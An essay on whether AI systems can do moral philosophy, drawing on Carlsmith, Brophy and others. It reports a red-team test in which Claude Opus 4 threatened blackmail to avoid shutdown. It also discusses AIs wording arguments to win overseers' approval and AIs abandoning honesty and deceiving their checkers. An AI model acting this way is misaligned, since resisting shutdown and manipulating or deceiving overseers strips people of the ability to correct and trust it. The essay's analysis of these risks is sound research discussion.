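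In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that such predictions would be easier for an AI than discovering moral truths that don't depend on us. If moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, someone could in principle verify them, but nobody can actually put Anna through a thousand years of reflection to see what she concludes. Her conclusion may also depend on which arguments she meets first, as McPherson pointed out. An AI that predicted every possible outcome perfectly would still need a rule for choosing among them, and which rule to use is partly a moral question.

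People may also fail to converge with one another. Suppose an AI predicts that Anna will come to think she must help distant strangers, that Tobias will still believe in his nine gods, and that Martin will still approve of random killing. If the AI acts only on what all three accept, it can't act on the view that random killing is wrong. If it follows the majority, it will conclude that random killing is wrong, but in Tobias's village it would also conclude that the winter-born owe obedience. Its designers could exclude Martin for having an unreasonable starting point, but they would then be using their own judgments to filter the starting judgments.

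Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that people may differ in how they reflect as well as in what they value. The question of whose philosophy an AI should follow therefore resembles the familiar question of whose values it should have, and he doesn't try to settle either. A reader who commented on the essay dislikes the idea of developers imposing their own philosophical tradition on everyone, but also dislikes the idea of having AI reproduce the whole range of human traditions, which disagree so much that many must be wrong.

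Carlsmith also rejects the most ambitious design, an AI that people trust to rewrite its own values without limit and then pursue the result with enormous power. He mentions Yudkowsky's argument that we couldn't even build a machine to maximise paperclips, because it would make odd objects that it classified as paperclips but we did not. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular AI puts on it. An AI can avoid lying without trying to be as honest as possible, so it has less reason to seek out strange cases. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and help people reflect.

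### How philosophical views extend to new cases

Even an AI that follows instructions will face situations that nobody has judged before. Carlsmith compares our existing judgments to a model's training examples. The judgments show how a concept like honesty applies to familiar cases, and philosophy helps us extend it to unfamiliar ones. He describes the usual procedure as reflective equilibrium, which can also overturn old judgments, as when someone who thought eating meat was fine decides it is wrong.

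Familiar cases may not determine how to extend our values to new ones. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if we double each number, and with 14 if we add two, then four, then six. Carlsmith's moral example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. He thinks that people who share a value system could extend it to this case in different ways, and that perhaps no way is objectively correct. We might still want it extended in *our* way, even though we can't say exactly what that is.

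An AI could therefore agree with us about familiar cases and disagree about new ones. Carlsmith calls a concept that largely overlaps with honesty "schmonesty", and a slightly inhuman way of extending concepts "schmilosophy". An AI with both might still be honest whenever it matters. But differences are most likely to appear in subtle cases, and we may be unable to tell whether they come from the AI's starting concept or its way of reasoning.

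Carlsmith gives two reasons why AIs might extend moral concepts differently from humans. First, even alien species would probably reason in similar ways about some conceptual questions, such as whether a new technology is safe. Training on other subjects may teach an AI to reason well about these questions, but not about ethics if human ethical reasoning depends on accidents of human psychology. Second, ethics lacks the feedback that forecasters get when events prove them wrong. Researchers can observe philosophers reaching a consensus, but the consensus may be mistaken.

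Carlsmith therefore separates an AI's ability to do human-like philosophy from its disposition to do it. A superintelligent AI would know how people would extend the concept of manipulation, but it might not use that knowledge. He expects the ability to come eventually with general intelligence, so he worries more about the disposition.

Manipulation is his main example of a concept that AIs must extend well. An AI that can predict how people will react to each thing it says has to decide which ways of influencing them are acceptable. It can't always ask them, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. The AI may also foresee that people would say yes to one description of the case and no to another. This problem affects any plan in which people approve an AI's moral conclusions. Order and wording changed philosophers' verdicts in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's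 experiments, and an AI could choose the order and wording that would get its conclusions approved.

Carlsmith defines human-like philosophy as the kind that people would endorse on reflection. We could hardly ask for more if there are no moral truths beyond what people would endorse on reflection. But if moral realism is true, an AI could do human-like philosophy perfectly and still extend a mistake that nearly everyone shares. Another commenter suspects that human-like philosophy should not be defined to include reflective equilibrium, and cites Singer among the method's critics. That seems right, because an AI that could reason only by this method would have trouble taking such criticism seriously.

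### Whether developers already use the method

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that language model training already resembles wide reflective equilibrium. He matches each stage of training to a part of the method. The last column below covers a separate question, whether a principle can overturn people's judgments at that stage.

| Stage | What happens | Brophy's counterpart | Can a principle overturn human judgments? |
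| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict text | Unfiltered initial judgments | No, the model fits the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates replies that people have selected | Considered judgments | No, the model fits the selected replies |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rank replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer | Filtering of initial judgments into considered ones | No, although training may average out scattered mistakes |
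| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A second model criticises replies by applying a written list of principles, called a constitution | Mutual adjustment | Yes, but the replies can't overturn the constitution |
| Red teaming | Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and developers train the model against what they find | Stress-testing the equilibrium | Only if the developers decide that it should |

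If most of the people who rank replies dislike being told to help distant strangers, a model trained on their rankings will learn to avoid saying it. Other raters would outvote a few careless ones, but training has no way to remove a preference that most raters share. Adding a constitution that requires equal concern for everyone has an advantage over using human feedback alone, because it could reverse this preference by making the second model rank the replies that the raters disliked above the ones they liked.

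A mistake in the constitution is harder to correct. In reflective equilibrium, a firm judgment about a case can overturn a principle. But Brophy notes that developers write the constitution and training does not revise it. The model can at most reinterpret it, as the US Supreme Court does with a constitution it can't amend. If the constitution included the principle that people owe nothing to strangers abroad, training would teach the model to apply that principle to every case it covers.

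The constitution's place in Brophy's scheme is also unclear. He lists early drafts of it among the considered judgments, its contents among the moral principles, and the whole document among the background theories. But Daniels's independence constraint requires background theories to have some support of their own. If a company writes the constitution, chooses the raters and tells them what to look for, the judgments, principles and background theories may all reflect the same opinions. The model's agreement with its constitution after training is also poor evidence for the constitution, because the training was designed to produce agreement. Similarly, the agreement between Anna's nine judgments and her principle was poor evidence for the principle once she had revised four of the judgments to fit it.

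Brophy acknowledges many of these differences. He says the designers, not the model, do the reflecting, and that developers usually want acceptable behaviour more than justified beliefs. His most important proposal is to score how well a model's moral judgments fit its constitution and various ethical theories. A persistently poor fit would lead to a human-led review of the constitution. He also suggests having models with different moral outlooks debate one another.

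Such a review would allow developers to revise either the constitution or the model, but the score doesn't show which one they should change. Suppose the review finds 400 conflicts between a principle of equal concern and the model's replies. The developers could retrain the model or delete one sentence from the constitution. Either would remove all 400 conflicts, and deleting the sentence would be much easier. Fitzhugh did the equivalent when he gave up equal rights. The reviewers would need some other reason to keep the principle, such as evidence that the raters' preferences arose because sympathy fades with distance. Brophy wants reviewers to consult research on moral psychology and bias, which is more likely than the score to help them choose.

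Brophy's main example of red teaming is a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. He describes this as a conflict between the model's principles and its judgments under stress. The test was valuable, but everyone already agreed that blackmail was wrong. Red teaming of this kind finds behaviour that violates the developers' standards. To find a mistake in the standards themselves, testers would have to look for cases where the model obeys them and the result still seems wrong.

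### What AI systems can now do in philosophy

An AI that improved on human moral views would need to be good at philosophy. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, argues that AI can already turn published theories into formal ones and search for counterexamples on a large scale. He expects the best results in fields like decision theory, where a computer can check much of the work. He also thinks AI can help where there are no definite answers, by considering thousands of positions and showing which can reach a rational equilibrium. As of October 2026, he knew of no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem, although AI had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry.

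In Freivogel's simulations, reflective equilibrium alone did not rule out any sentence, so knowing which positions can reach equilibrium may not narrow the choice much. A map of possible equilibria would be more useful if it also showed what someone would have to give up to hold each position, such as a well-supported factual claim.

The philosopher Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have built a prototype of Pensatura, a system that could record such costs. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes how it coordinates many AI tasks that look up sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It saves the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. Each saved argument includes its premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and other arguments can attack the premises or this claim. The prototype also has tools for estimating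 probabilities and uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It already uses about 2 billion tokens a day.

Pensatura currently addresses philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give an AI that helped design its own safety tests. Clay wants it to eventually give policymakers and doctors philosophical judgments quickly enough to affect their decisions. Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, introduced the post there. He has doubts about treating philosophy as a way to get answers and about trying to make it efficient.

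Lean can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. It would accept as valid the argument that weak people need masters, that a certain group of people is weak, and that this group therefore needs masters. Pensatura's record of arguments may do more to correct moral mistakes. Someone may support a principle with a background theory that rests on the same judgment as the principle. This circularity is easy to miss in a long argument, but a good record would reveal it.

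Philosophical skill is hard to measure, but some evidence suggests that it improves as models do. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) finds that newer models and larger versions usually judge philosophical arguments better, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. The researchers had worried that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which would seriously impair moral reflection. Their ranking shows no sign of this, but a model could judge most arguments well and still avoid questioning a few ideas that its developers care about.

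*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) presents a small benchmark for the narrower skill of reasoning step by step from a moral principle to a verdict. A model needs this skill to test a principle on new cases, but it can apply a bad principle as carefully as a good one. Whole essays are harder to assess. In the *AI Philosophy Competition*, a committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge essays written mainly by AI, with results due at the end of January 2027.

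### Grading an AI that reasons better than its graders

Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger admits that reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more coherent without correcting its wrong starting points, and describes two plans that might do better.

The "escalating ladder" relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers prefer. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. If several separate ladders led to the same moral view, Bentham's Bulldog would take this as evidence that the view was right.

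The plan depends on the graders' standards surviving every step. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing sound standards to the next, and lost standards never return, the chance that they survive 20 generations is only about 36 percent. Agreement between ladders is also weaker evidence than it seems if all the AIs learned from the same text and the first graders came from the same profession, because the ladders would then not be independent, like Lewis's witnesses after they had talked to each other.

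Human standards may also shift. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymous answers to philosophical questions. As they became more familiar with AI and recognised its formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as philosophical thinking. They may have learned what good philosophy requires, or been protecting it from machines. The sample is too small to generalise much from, but proposals that rely on human graders need graders who can tell whether their standards are improving or becoming defensive.

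The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the other plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about cases and another to simple general principles. The developers would test the AIs on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting whose answers people can check, then ask the one that did best about ethics.

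Shulman's plan could supply outside evidence on how to weigh intuitions about cases against principles, which reflective equilibrium leaves open. The best weights in physics may not be the best in ethics, though. The plan also doesn't test moral starting points, because two AIs that reasoned identically would get the same scores in mathematics and forecasting even if only one of them shared Martin's belief about random killing.

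Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right starting intuitions may be necessary, but expects superintelligent AIs to lack common human biases, such as our failure to grasp the scale of large problems. Bentham's Bulldog also considers whether an AI that feels no pain could understand why pain is bad, and replies that AIs will pick up many of our intuitions from human text. They may pick up our biases from the same text. Training on forecasts could remove a bias about scale, because the bias would cause measurable errors. It would not correct an AI that cared too little about distant strangers, because that would not make its forecasts wrong.

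### What greater systematizing power changes

In many ways, a more powerful reasoner would be better at wide reflective equilibrium than any person. It could test a principle on a million cases, think of rival principles that no philosopher has proposed, and trace a judgment back through centuries of writing to see whose interests the judgment served. It would have noticed Fitzhugh's contradiction about equality, and it could have used every newspaper advertisement for a runaway to check his claim that slaves were content.

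The same abilities would help it defend a belief. Suppose that one in every thousand possible background theories fits the known facts and supports a particular false belief. A person who considers 20 theories has about a 2 percent chance of finding one that does. Suppose also that if the belief were true, that person would have a 30 percent chance of finding a good defence. Finding one would then be strong evidence for the belief, because it is about 15 times as likely if the belief is true. A machine that considers 10,000 theories would find a defence more than 99.99 percent of the time even if the belief were false, so finding one is almost no evidence that the belief is true.

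A machine that searches long enough will find an impressive argument against almost any sound judgment, including the judgment that random killing is wrong. If it gives up every judgment that faces an objection it can't answer, it will lose good judgments along with bad ones.

Whether greater power corrects mistakes or entrenches them therefore depends partly on how the AI weighs what it finds. It should search equally hard on both sides and compare the best cases for each. It should also consider how many assumptions a defence needs and how likely they are. A theory that needs five independent assumptions, each as likely as not, has only about a 3 percent chance of being entirely true, and searching through more theories of this kind doesn't make any of them more probable. An AI that has already decided which belief to keep will tend to overestimate how likely its assumptions are. Strohmaier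 says that philosophical results will improve with spending on computing power. But if one side of a moral dispute can afford a far larger search, its position may look better supported only because it spent more.

If graders reward an AI for convincing arguments, training will make it better at finding arguments that convince them. The commenter who disliked both answers about whose philosophy to follow also doubts that human evaluations are safe once a superhuman AI is optimising for them. AIs might also become better than people at most things while remaining poor at philosophy. The commenter fears that it would then be too late to stop, unless the AIs recognised their own weakness.

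Even a fair and honest search needs some basis for choosing between moral views. Greater reasoning power helps most when a view relies on factual claims, because the AI can check them against evidence, much of which is recorded in the text it learned from. If two views differ only in a basic moral judgment, as Tobias's theology differs from its reversed version, a more powerful reasoner will describe both more fully without finding a reason to prefer either. If most of the reasoner's other judgments share the same mistake, greater power will make it better at removing the few that don't.

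### Telling a correction from a drift

People can't evaluate an AI's surprising moral conclusion just by comparing it with their own views, since a real correction would also conflict with those. They could instead test how the AI reflects when they already know which judgments are mistaken. Carlsmith recommends letting AIs reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting to see what happens. Researchers could plant a moral mistake in some copies of an AI, leave the corresponding sound judgment in others, and count how often reflection removes each.

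An AI that was very good at finding mistaken moral judgments could still make people's moral views worse if it was slightly too willing to reject sound ones. Suppose 5 percent of people's judgments are mistaken, and the AI rejects 80 percent of the mistaken ones and 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 judgments, it would reject 40 of the 50 mistaken ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only about 30 percent of its revisions would be corrections. If it rejected just 1 percent of the sound judgments, that share would rise to about 81 percent.

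In this test, researchers can plant only mistakes they recognise, and the AI has probably read the arguments against those. It may do much worse on a mistake nobody has noticed. Models trained only on old texts would provide a harder test, if researchers could make them reason well enough.

People can also examine the reasons for a particular revision by checking its factual claims, consulting those it would affect, and seeing whether it depends on a moral judgment they accept on other grounds. They should have separate copies of the AI argue for the old view and the new one, and vary the order in which different groups hear them. If people's agreement depends on which side they hear first, it is weak evidence for either view. Tools for inspecting a model's internal activity might show whether the reasons it gives are the ones that led to its conclusion, though Brophy warns that models' explanations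 of their own reasoning may be made up afterwards.

None of this works if the AI deceives the people checking it. Carlsmith mentions that an AI committed to honesty might reflect, decide that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and begin to lie. In wide reflective equilibrium, even the judgment that lying is wrong is open to revision. But an AI can consider an argument against honesty, and even report that it finds the argument convincing, without acting on it. Developers could let it question anything while requiring it to act honestly and abide by human decisions.

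This precaution has a drawback if the AI is right. Condorcet's caution would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades after he concluded that slavery was wrong. An AI that discovered a comparable wrong would have to wait while people checked its reasoning, and many of those people might benefit from that wrong.
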